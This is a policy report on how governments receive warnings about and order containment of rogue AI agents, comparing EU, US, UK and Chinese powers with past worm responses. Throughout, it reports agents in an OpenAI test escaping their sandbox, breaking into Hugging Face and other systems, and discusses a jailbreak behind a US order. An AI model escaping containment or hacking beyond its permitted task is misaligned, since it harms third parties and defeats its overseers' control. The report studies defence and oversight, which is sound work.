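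### Did the Hugging Face break-in have to be reported?

OpenAI did report the break-in to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act required it to. They dispute both whether the harm was serious enough and whether the Act applies to a model that escapes from a test.

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta think the break-in arguably fits none of these categories. But the Commission's non-binding guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, and the code sets a deadline for reporting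 them, which would make little sense if they never counted. The break-in also arguably did serious harm to Hugging Face's property, since the company had to repair its production systems.

The word "irreversible" causes a further problem during a live incident. Staff at a power company may know within minutes that an agent has cut off electricity, but not whether the damage is permanent. A developer that reads the definition strictly could wait to find out before reporting.

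Article 3 of the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible was never released. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the break-in probably falls outside the reporting rules because Article 2(8) exempts pre-market testing. But DIGITAL SME, a business association, points out in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* that another of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. Recital 115, in the Act's preamble, also supports a broad reading. As reproduced by DATUREX, a data protection consultancy, it covers serious incidents caused by "the development or use of the model". Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the incident reportable but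 warn that future ones may not be.

The case for a duty to report seems slightly stronger here, largely because a released model took part. It would be much weaker if unreleased models alone had carried out the same break-in. The Medicare agent ran on an unreleased model, and developers usually test their most capable systems before release, so the exemption could exclude some of the incidents that governments would most want to know about.

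Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The investigation may lead to a ruling. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act reaches.

For now, developers are the first to decide whether an incident must be reported. Euractiv reports that OpenAI filed no formal report about a May incident in which its agents targeted the software registry RubyGems, and suggests that the company reads "serious incident" narrowly. OpenAI says its agents used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm claims that they tried to exploit security flaws. The Next Web, citing Reuters, says the Commission confirmed receiving a report about the wiki case, but Euractiv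 says OpenAI did not report it.

California's test is harder to meet. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as one of four things: tampering with or theft of a model's weights that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over a billion dollars in damage); loss of control that causes death or injury; or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The break-in injured nobody and fell far short of the catastrophe threshold, so it could qualify only if it involved deception. The deception must also show a materially increased risk of catastrophe and occur outside a test designed to elicit it.

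On a broad reading, the definition covers this breakout because the agents subverted OpenAI's controls when they left the sandbox, and the test was meant to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. Hundreds of agents coordinating an attack also suggest a greater risk of catastrophe. On a narrow reading, the definition doesn't cover it, because using a software flaw is not deceiving anyone, and the agents left messages that OpenAI's staff could and did read. The narrow reading fits the wording better, and Fischer and Presta find that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition.

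### The case against very short deadlines

If developers had to report every suspected loss of control within 24 hours, authorities might receive more warnings than they could read. A cautious company could report every agent that tried a password it should not have used. Even without that volume of warnings, Services Australia was slow to open one email.

NIS2 partly addresses the problem of delay by requiring little at first. The early warning need only state, where applicable, whether the organisation suspects an unlawful or malicious act and whether other countries might be affected. The Commission seems to expect more from AI developers. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told them that "you have to be quite precise and accurate" about the measures they plan to take. That standard is reasonable for a final report, but applying it to a first warning would encourage the same delay as in the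 Medicare case.

Fear of punishment could also keep companies from reporting incidents. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, but the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. If Australia adopts both its planned reporting duty and the proposed criminal offence, a company's own report could help convict it. This risk is smaller in the United States for now, because the main federal hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally gained unauthorised access, which is hard to show when an agent acted by itself.

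Legal protection can reduce this fear. Under NIS2, notifying does not in itself increase an organisation's liability. The Commission also says that a report under Article 55 is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* by the law firm network act legal. Neither rule stops a regulator from using the facts in a report to open a case. A stronger protection would bar the use of the first warning as evidence, but still allow penalties for staying silent and prosecution based on independently found evidence. Nobody has tested this on AI developers, but it would remove one reason to consult lawyers before sending a warning.

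### Who has to warn other governments?

Almost all of these duties require only that a company tell a regulator. The clearest exceptions are in the European Union. Under Article 73, national authorities must immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident. NIS2 also requires governments to warn each other. When a significant incident concerns two or more member states, the authority that receives the report must inform the other affected states and ENISA without undue delay. This duty covers cyber incidents in general, however, and applies only within the Union.

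The Digital Omnibus introduced a less helpful route for companies that develop both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it. These companies will normally report to the AI Office instead of a national authority, and the office must then promptly inform the country where the provider or its legal representative is located. If such a system caused a serious incident in Spanish schools and the provider's representative was in Dublin, the amendment would require the office to tell Ireland, but it does not mention Spain. Reports about AI in critical infrastructure still go to the country where the incident happened. Coordination was already difficult. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge*, found that officials regarded national single points of contact as key but expected no quick solution.

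There are even fewer rules for sharing incident reports with or between countries outside the European Union. California's Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the federal government, but SB 53 does not require it to and sets out no way to share them with foreign governments. The AI Act's reporting articles do not require the AI Office to warn countries outside the Union. Countries have accepted a duty of this kind for disease outbreaks, under the International Health Regulations.

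The gap remains despite three international arrangements, which do other work. One is the network of AI safety institutes, called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science since December 2025. Its members, which include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Australia and the EU, compare methods for testing models and run joint tests. This work doesn't require staff to be on call at night. The members' experts know one another, which could help informally.

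The OECD's common reporting framework, published in 2025, lists 29 items that an incident report can contain, seven of them mandatory. In its draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission (2025) says it seeks to align with the framework wherever possible. Shared fields would make a report from one country easier to read in another, but the framework sets no deadline and reporting under it is voluntary. The OECD also runs a public monitor, but it collects incidents from published news and so cannot warn governments before the press does. Its entry *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), which has an AI-written summary, is dated 21 July, the day OpenAI told the public.

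The G7's Hiroshima process also has a reporting framework, but it invites developers to publish voluntary accounts of how they manage risk. Separately, the G7 has a 24-hour network of police contact points that helps investigators preserve electronic evidence in other countries before someone deletes it, but this network has no AI role. So none of the arrangements made for AI includes a public commitment to receive warnings at all hours.

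Some companies have round-the-clock contacts with their own governments. The Chinese developer Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it has a 24-hour duty roster and a 24-hour communication protocol with relevant agencies. If one of its agents attacked servers in Singapore at midnight, Chinese officials might learn of it quickly, but Singapore would depend on its own defenders noticing the attack or on someone in China choosing to call.

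## Who has the power to order an AI agent stopped?

A government can receive a warning in time and still have no legal authority over the company that could stop the agent. Different companies, often in different countries, run the services an agent depends on. Cutting off any one of those services stops or hinders the agent.

| Where to cut | Who controls it | Whose authorities can normally order it | What may survive |
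|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | The developer, or whoever runs a copy of the model | The developer's home country | Stolen or openly published copies |
| Customer accounts | The company that issued them | That company's home country | Other accounts, including new ones |
| Cloud servers | The hosting provider | The country where the server stands or where the provider is based | Copies at other providers |
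| Domain names | Registrars and registries (Verisign, in Virginia, runs .com) | The registrar's or registry's country | Traffic sent straight to numerical addresses |
| Network traffic | Internet providers | Each country, for its own networks | Traffic that takes another route or looks normal |
| The victim's own systems | The victim | The victim's country | The agent, which can try another target |

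Cutting model access can stop an agent everywhere at once, but it also cuts off every honest customer of the same model unless the developer can block only that agent. An affected authority can more easily order the cuts in the last two rows, which protect only its own territory. Technical teams often persuade companies to make these cuts voluntarily, so legal powers are a fallback.

### The European Union

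Article 93 of the AI Act grants one of the few containment powers that legislators wrote for AI models. The Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request that the provider of a general-purpose model reduce a risk or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". A provider that ignores a request faces the same maximum fine as one that fails to report an incident.

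The ordinary procedure is slow because the Commission must evaluate the model and find "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level" before it can demand measures to reduce a risk. The Act does not set that condition for a withdrawal. Under a rule borrowed from EU product law, a company gets at least ten working days to respond before an order. If the matter is too urgent for that, officials hear the company afterwards, so an order within a day seems legally possible.

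Article 93's limited reach is a bigger problem. It applies to models on the European market, and the Medicare agent ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so there would have been nothing to withdraw. The article also binds only the model's provider, so it gives the Commission no power over a company that rents servers to an agent.

Under the NIS2 directive, national authorities can give essential organisations, including large cloud and telecoms companies, binding instructions on "measures necessary to prevent or remedy an incident", with a deadline. They must normally let the organisation comment first, but may skip this step when it would delay urgent action, so the process could work within hours. But NIS2 is about how organisations protect their own systems, and it is less clear that an authority could use it to make a cloud company close the account of a customer whose agent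 is attacking somebody else. The national laws that implement the directive also differ.

### The United States

In the clearest recent example of a government taking a leading AI model offline, the US government used trade law. On Friday 12 June 2026, at 5.21 pm, Anthropic received a letter telling it to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals anywhere, including those it employed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported at 12.25 am the next day that the company had done so, which means the order took effect within about seven hours.

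A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government did not publish the letter or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* inferred that the department had used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it privately inform a company that it needs a licence for exports that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the letter instead cited the Act's power over emerging and foundational technologies. On either account, the department needed only to send a private letter to one company.

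The government's concern, as Anthropic understood it, was a jailbreak, meaning a way around the model's safeguards. No agent had escaped. The same tool would suit a live incident poorly because it controls which people may have access. Under its terms, American staff could have kept running the models and continued an internal test like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. But the developer would have had to lock out its foreign engineers, some of whom might be tracing the agent.

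Older emergency powers fit less well:

- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions and freeze property in which foreigners have an interest. The president must first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes "in whole or substantial part" from outside the country. For malicious cyber activity that step dates from 2015, and U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75* (2023) records a further order under the same emergency eight years later, so a new order could follow quickly. It would suit a foreign agent on rented American servers. It would not suit a Californian company's agent that nobody abroad had any part in.
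- The Defense Production Act lets the president put certain contracts first when this is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Its main use is to make companies supply something. The government could use it within days to move a security firm's staff or spare computing power to the response, but it is a poor tool for switching things off. Congress also has to renew most of the Act periodically.
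- Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close wire communication facilities, which might include parts of the internet, after proclaiming "a state or threat of war". The closure could be fast, but an accident in a company's test is not a war, and the collateral damage would be enormous.

Courts are more promising. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order on the day someone asks for it, without hearing the other side, if the applicant shows that "immediate and irreparable injury" would otherwise follow. The order lasts up to 14 days, and a judge can extend it. But the applicant needs a legal claim and a defendant it can name, and Hugging Face could not name OpenAI until 20 July.

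Judges can also authorise work on victims' machines. In April 2021 the FBI obtained a warrant to delete hackers' back doors from hundreds of privately owned Microsoft Exchange email servers in the United States without asking the owners. Containing an AI agent would require something similar if copies of it were scattered across machines whose owners didn't know about them. However, the FBI operation came about six weeks after Microsoft had disclosed the flaws, and it removed a known file that did not move.

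### What the White House accord adds

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, under an order announced the same day (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the controls should monitor what models can do and give oversight staff enough authority to keep the models from hacking other systems.

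The accord gives no official the power to stop a model. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball found that the White House had announced no way to enforce it. It may later "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", according to the text quoted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Amazon and Microsoft, which run two of the largest cloud businesses, have not signed it, so its promises don't cover many of the servers an escaped agent might rent.

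The administration has since created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported in October that Clayton would lead it. The task force soon told developers to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. In December the six companies agreed to have an internal team monitoring model safety, an external auditor and a timetable for technical controls by the end of the year. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that these pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

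The internal team could matter most in a live incident. In June and July, OpenAI's staff saw the early signs and treated them as faults to fix. A team with authority to halt a test might have acted on them. An auditor who reports to a board committee works far too slowly to intervene during an incident.

Other American arrangements apply before a model is released. An executive order of 2 June directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for dealing with developers at that stage (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*). By August the White House had no plans to publish the framework, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Other governments therefore cannot plan around any triggers for action it may contain.

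### The United Kingdom and China

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the British government make emergency regulations when an event threatens "serious damage to human welfare", the environment or security. These regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can. Damage to welfare includes disruption of communications, energy, money supply or health services, so an agent that shut down hospitals would qualify. The need must be urgent, and existing law must be too slow or too weak to meet it. A senior minister can make the regulations alone if waiting for the usual royal order would cause serious delay, so the process could take only hours. Ministers have been reluctant to use Part 2 and did not use it even for Covid-19, which suggests that they would look for a narrower power.

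Under the Communications Act 2003, the Secretary of State can have the regulator Ofcom suspend or restrict a network or communications service to protect the public from a threat to public safety or health, or in the interests of national security. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would also let ministers direct regulated organisations to act against a cyber threat to national security, and would bring data centres under regulation. Both routes are faster than emergency regulations and reach infrastructure in Britain, but they would give a minister little control over a model running in Oregon.

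China has begun to fit AI into its general emergency system. As Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) describe in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, the Emergency Response Law divides the handling of any emergency into four phases: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI services. The guidelines cover AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and direct providers to act swiftly.

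The guidelines are advice to companies, and the power to compel comes from other laws. The Cybersecurity Law lets the authorities restrict network communications in a particular region during a major security incident, to protect national security and public order, if the State Council, China's cabinet, decides on or approves it. The rules for generative AI also provide for technical measures against foreign services that break them, which in practice means blocking those services. The law sets no deadline for the State Council's approval, so the speed depends on politics. Zhang and colleagues judge that China's preparations for catastrophic AI risks remain underdeveloped, and that its present rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. Even so, China's existing power to cut off a region or a foreign service gives it an unusually direct way to protect its own networks.

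### Orders at the border

One rule of international law limits all these powers. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power "in any form in the territory of another State" unless some rule permits it. Without such a rule, British police cannot seize a server in Singapore, and a French regulator cannot enforce an order there.

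An authority can still affect what happens abroad by giving orders to a company in its jurisdiction. The American letter in June stopped people in every country from using Fable 5, because Anthropic is in the United States and controls access centrally. The company's location therefore matters more than the server's. This is true even inside the EU, because NIS2 generally places a cloud company under the authority of the member state where it has its main establishment. If that is Luxembourg, the regulator there supervises the company's servers in Frankfurt, and Germany has to ask Luxembourg for help or use its police powers to seize the machines.

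Governments could also disable a foreign server remotely without permission. They disagree about whether this breaks international law, and an unexplained intrusion from another state during an AI incident would look like part of the attack.

The main treaty for urgent requests is the Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which about 80 countries have joined. Article 35 requires each member to have a contact point available around the clock to help with investigations. These contacts can give technical advice, have data preserved for at least 60 days, collect evidence and help locate suspects. The article does not list shutting down a server among their tasks, although a contact may know whom to call. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* notes that the network serves only members of the convention, and only for specific law enforcement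 purposes.

Article 32 is the convention's exception to the territorial rule. It lets police in one member country read public data anywhere, and obtain private data stored in another member country if someone with lawful authority to disclose it agrees. Hugging Face could have shown its own records to foreign police under this article, wherever it stored them. But the article covers only access to data and has no provision for deleting a program or stopping a machine.

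The convention also applies only when there is a crime. Its hacking offences require intent, and in both main breaches of 2026 the agents broke in without anyone telling them to. Police can open an investigation before they know whether anyone intended the breach, so the intent requirement need not block a first request. It could become an obstacle once a developer explains that the attack was an accident, which is when the developer's cooperation matters most.

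The United Nations adopted its own cybercrime convention in December 2024 and opened it for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. It also sets up a round-the-clock network for investigations. Its advantage is wider membership, since China and Russia, which stayed out of the Budapest Convention, both signed. It takes effect 90 days after the 40th country ratifies it, which may take a while, as the UN convention against corruption needed almost two years to collect 30 ratifications. Like the older treaty, it is designed for investigating and prosecuting crime. Human rights groups object that governments could use its broad evidence powers against journalists and critics.

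### Emotet: containment in eight countries at once

Police have shut down a dangerous network across many borders before. Criminals spread a program called Emotet by email, then rented out access to the computers it infected. The US Justice Department counted more than 1.6 million infected machines between April 2020 and January 2021. The criminals controlled them through several hundred servers around the world, arranged in layers so that losing a few would not matter.

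Germany's federal police began investigating Emotet in August 2018. They found servers in Germany, traced these to others abroad, and asked each country concerned for legal help. In the last week of January 2021, authorities in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine acted together, with the EU agencies Europol and Eurojust coordinating. Two of the three main servers were in the Netherlands. Police took control of the network from within and redirected infected computers to police servers. They then used Emotet's update system to send those computers a harmless replacement, which removed itself on 25 April.

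Each country used its own law on its own territory, and they all acted at the same time, so none needed a power to act abroad. This is the right model for an agent that works through several hosting providers. The difficulty is that preparation took about 29 months, whereas OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face and were out of its systems within about five days of reaching the internet.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the police. They wanted to identify and arrest people, which takes longer than shutting down servers and requires secrecy. They also spent much of the time finding the servers, whereas a cooperative AI developer could supply a list from its records in hours. Legal requests would still need to go to every country on that list, but governments could draft those in advance. The takedown disrupted Emotet only until November 2021, about ten months later, when another criminal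 network helped rebuild it.

### Grok: many countries, separate orders

In December 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began producing thousands of sexualised images an hour of real people, including children, without their consent. Just Security lists the responses. Indonesia and Malaysia banned Grok. Britain's Ofcom opened an investigation, French authorities raided the Paris offices of the social network X, and India demanded compliance reports. Brazil's chief prosecutor set a five-day deadline. The European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents, and California's attorney general told xAI to stop.

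The bans cut off access in two countries and the Commission's order protected evidence, but investigations do not stop anything by themselves. In mid-January, xAI announced that it would prevent such images in places where they were illegal, so users elsewhere could still make them.

An enforceable order from the home authority would have been enough to stop Grok, so Just Security goes a little too far in concluding that nobody could have stopped it without effective coordination between countries. The letter to Anthropic showed this five months later, when one department did in an evening what a dozen authorities had failed to do in weeks. California did act, and xAI's limits came at about the same time, but the federal government issued no enforceable order. Coordination might have added pressure on xAI, but it would not have given Jakarta or London a power that only American authorities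 had.

Separate national orders are also better suited to a case like Grok than to an agent incident. A country that objects to images can accept a block based on the user's location, because the block keeps the service from its own residents. But an agent can do damage outside its user's country. If a developer disabled an agent only for users in Indonesia, a copy started by a user in Texas could still break into a bank in Jakarta. Affected authorities therefore need the agent stopped at its source rather than blocked country by country.

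### The case against strong emergency powers

The speed of the June order is also the best argument against giving officials more power of this kind. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the concern, and that the government had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which revealed minor flaws that other public models could also find. If so, the government withdrew a product used by hundreds of millions of people over minor flaws and on verbal evidence alone. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, and officials did not publish their side. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day (quoted in Willison, 2026). The reversal could mean that the order was a mistake or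 that somebody had fixed the problem.

Secrecy makes abuse hard to rule out. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security notes that this led some to suspect the government was targeting the company. A minister who can shut down one developer's model overnight could use that power to punish a critic or help a competitor, and outsiders would struggle to tell such an order from a legitimate one.

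An order made in good faith can still harm innocent users. In 2014 a US court, without first hearing from No-IP, let Microsoft take over domains belonging to the internet address service, which criminals were using to control infected computers. Microsoft meant to filter out the criminals and let everyone else through, but its systems could not handle the traffic, and by No-IP's count millions of legitimate addresses stopped working. An order against an AI model may also affect people using it to defend against an attack. Hugging Face used AI to detect and analyse the July intrusion, and a blanket order against a model could leave other victims without a tool they were relying on.

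Some critics of the June order still want governments to have some power to intervene. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Just Security wants the Commerce Department to explain what threat it saw and what a company must do to end the restrictions. It also warns that without broader AI safety rules, the government may have only one-off private letters to use.

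An order that had to wait for a full hearing would be useless within hours. Existing laws suggest that an authority could act first, hear the company soon afterwards, and let the order lapse unless somebody independent renews it. The EU's urgent procedures allow the hearing to follow the order. British emergency regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. The June restrictions would have needed approval from outside the government after one week under a rule like Britain's, or after two weeks under one like that for American restraining orders. An order could also start with the agent's own accounts and servers, and extend to the whole model only if that didn't stop the agent.

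These safeguards protect the company and, indirectly, its customers at home, but they do little for people abroad. A hospital in Kenya that depended on a model would have no standing in an American emergency hearing, and its government would have no right to advance notice of the order.

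## What do computer emergency response teams show about cooperation within hours?

Computer emergency response teams work across borders to contain computer attacks, though none can order another to act. One team sends technical details, and whoever controls the affected account, server or domain name acts on them. An AI agent that breaks into computers leaves some of the same traces as a human intruder, so these teams are the closest thing governments have to a working network for a live AI incident.

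### How the network began

On 2 November 1988, a program written by Robert Morris, a graduate student, began copying itself across the internet. It reached an estimated 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those connected. Researchers at several universities soon worked out how to stop it, but they had trouble telling others because many sites had disconnected for safety and could no longer receive email. Within weeks, the US defence research agency DARPA set up the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University to give people one place to report an attack and get advice.

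Other organisations then founded their own teams, with different funders, reporting rules and users to protect. According to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), differences in language, time zone and conventions made it hard for these teams to work together. The WANK worm of October 1989, which spread through networks at NASA and the US Department of Energy, exposed the problem, and the teams formed FIRST in response in 1990. It had European members by 1992, according to BCS, the British professional body for computing. FIRST (2017) counted 387 teams in 83 countries.

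### How warnings travel

A team that wants to join FIRST needs two existing members as sponsors and a site visit. The vetting takes time, but it happens before an emergency. When a message arrives overnight, the duty officer already knows that the sender is genuine and can look up whom to call. OpenAI had no such contact at Services Australia, and its Medicare warning sat unread in a public inbox.

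Vetting also keeps people out. In *Trusting Infrastructure*, Slayton and Clarke (2020) describe response teams as a tight-knit community that struggled to keep up with attacks but could not easily trust newcomers. A young AI company would need to find sponsors well before it had anything urgent to report.

Teams mark sensitive messages with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that FIRST maintains. Only the individuals who receive a RED message may see it. Recipients may share an AMBER message with colleagues and clients who need to know, and a stricter version of AMBER excludes clients. GREEN messages may be shared within the wider security community, and CLEAR messages with anyone. The labels save time because recipients do not have to ask what they may pass on. They have no legal force, but a team that ignores them may stop receiving warnings. A label that is too strict can slow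 the response, because an officer who receives a RED warning about an AI agent has to ask the sender's permission before telling a minister or another country.

The most useful part of a warning is usually a list of indicators, which are traces of an attack that others can search for in their own systems. They include the numerical addresses of attacking servers, domain names, and hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from files. Software can check thousands of indicators against a network's records in minutes, and the recipient does not need to know who is behind the attack. Participants in RAND's exercise wanted incompatible responses when they blamed different culprits, but teams in Brazil and Poland can block the same server even if they disagree about who is using it.

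### Conficker: 50,000 names a day

The Conficker worm began to spread through Windows computers in November 2008, four weeks after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used. On 20 November, about 3,000 infected machines an hour were probing one research network. By nine the next morning, the figure was 115,000. The fullest account is The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), which the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned. It relies on interviews with 15 members of the group that fought the worm.

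Each infected machine used the date to compute a list of 250 domain names, then tried to contact each one for instructions. The worm's author could compute the same list and could have controlled the machines by registering just one name. But researchers reverse-engineered the worm and learned to compute the lists too, including those for future days. They could then register the names before the author did and point them at a sinkhole, a server that records which infected machines connect and sends them no instructions.

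At first, a few researchers registered the domain names the Conficker worm would try by hand. One small firm, Support Intelligence, was registering about 500 a day, largely with its own money. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) recounts that the firm asked for help from Piscitello's employer, ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system. On 28 January 2009, ten weeks after the outbreak, the volunteers set up a mailing list. In early February, people from ICANN, Microsoft, the FBI and the main registries (the companies that run endings such as .com) met in Atlanta. ICANN agreed to waive its fees, which nobody had asked it to do before. By 12 February the group had registered every name the worm would try for the next ten days.

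T.J. Campana of Microsoft led at first, followed by Rodney Joffe of the registry company Neustar. Neither had formal authority over the other members. About a dozen people made the main decisions by consensus, and one member recalled that "we couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Each registry could block a domain name because it controlled its own list. Three companies ran the five domain endings that the first version used, so a handful of people could agree to block all of its names. The group also took down some existing sites that looked suspicious, with no regulator checking its choices. It took down a few legitimate sites by mistake and restored them when their owners complained.

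The malware's author was watching the group and, four days after it announced itself, released a version that could receive updates without using a domain name. Another version followed within weeks. From 1 April, it would generate 50,000 domain names a day across more than 100 national and generic endings, and the group had less than three weeks to prepare. ICANN had never tried to reach all the national registries in an emergency, and Piscitello found that some of its contact details were wrong or led to people who could not make decisions. Some registries wanted a court order before they would act, and one thought ICANN was threatening it. The Rendon Group reports that the vast majority still cooperated and that the responders had blocked all the names on 1 April.

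That last claim is hard to reconcile with the few registries that said the plan would break their national law. Small gaps mattered because each machine with the new version tried 500 of the 50,000 names each day. Suppose the group had blocked 99 per cent of the names and the author had registered the remaining 500. A machine picking 500 names at random would have had about a 0.7 per cent chance (0.99⁵⁰⁰) of missing all of the author's names, so the author could have reached almost the whole network in a day. A similar effort against an AI agent would face the same problem if the agent needed only one working account.

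On 10 and 17 March, the group left at least two names unregistered because of errors in preparing the lists, and more machines upgraded to the new version. Nearly a million upgraded in all. On 7 April, the author got round the blocked names by sending out a further version through direct connections between infected machines. This version installed a program that sent spam and another that sold fake antivirus software.

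Members counted the operation as a success because nobody used Conficker for a major attack. That is plausible, but nobody knows what the worm's author intended, and the publicity may have scared the author off. Members judged the cleanup of infected computers much more harshly, and one called it an "absolute failure". A year after the outbreak, the first two versions were still on between five and thirteen million machines.

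Governments had little to do with this. Individual officials heard about the worm through friends, but staff from US-CERT, then the American national team, joined the mailing list only in mid-March. Members complained that they gave the government information and received almost none back. The US government's most useful contribution was to fund SRI, the research institute whose analysis of the worm the group relied on.

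### WannaCry: six hours on a Friday

The response to Conficker shows how widely technical people can cooperate, but that cooperation took weeks to build. WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files for ransom, is better evidence about cooperation within hours. According to Europol, it infected more than 230,000 computers in at least 150 countries within a day. England's National Health Service (NHS) was one of its best-known victims.

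Two official inquiries, Smart's *Lessons learned review of the WannaCry Ransomware Cyber Attack* (2018) and the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), reconstruct the NHS response to WannaCry. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the worm, gave his own account of when events happened in MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017). His employer told Congress when the decisive step began (Neino, *Prepared Testimony of Salim Neino, Chief Executive Officer, Kryptos Logic*, 2017).

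| UK time, 12 May 2017 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 09:00 | The worm starts to spread |
| Just after 13:00 | The NHS's cyber team alerts the health department after reports from four hospital trusts |
| About 14:30 | Hutchins returns from lunch and finds a sharing platform full of reports from the NHS |
| About 15:00 | His team finds an unregistered domain name in the worm's code, then registers it |
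| 16:00 | With 16 trusts affected, NHS England declares a major incident |
| 16:55 | The cyber team sends technical advice to the whole NHS |
| 17:00 | NHS England takes part in a briefing with the health secretary |
| About 18:30 | Hutchins learns that registering the name has stopped the worm |

Registering the name was routine for Hutchins, who had registered several thousand in the previous year to count infected machines. He did not know that WannaCry tried to contact this name before encrypting anything and shut down if it got an answer. Both inquiries place the stop in the evening, when people understood what had happened. Neino reports that the name was found at about three in the afternoon, so the worm had probably stopped before NHS England declared an emergency.

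For about three hours, nobody knew that registering the domain name had stopped the worm. A colleague who checked the code initially told Hutchins that the registration had set off the encryption. Hutchins found that this was wrong by running the worm twice, once with the name reachable and once without. The colleague could easily have been right. Hutchins had registered the name before anyone knew what the worldwide effects would be, but a more cautious organisation might have spent the afternoon studying the code while the worm kept spreading.

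Hutchins was lucky to stop the worm, but existing contacts and infrastructure helped him. He saw the reports on a sharing platform belonging to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, another researcher quickly got him a sample of the worm, and his company already had sinkholes running. Afterwards the Centre made sure that others did not mistake those sinkholes for criminal servers, while the FBI and the volunteer group Shadowserver helped to warn victims abroad.

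The response went less smoothly inside the NHS. The health department had a plan for a cyberattack but had never tested it locally, and the National Audit Office found that it was not immediately clear who should lead. Hospitals reported the attack to several bodies, including the police. Some decided to shut down their email because central advice had not arrived in time, so they could not receive that advice by email when it came. Staff used telephones and WhatsApp instead. The sites that disconnected in 1988 had also lost a way to receive advice when they tried to protect themselves.

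### What the European network did

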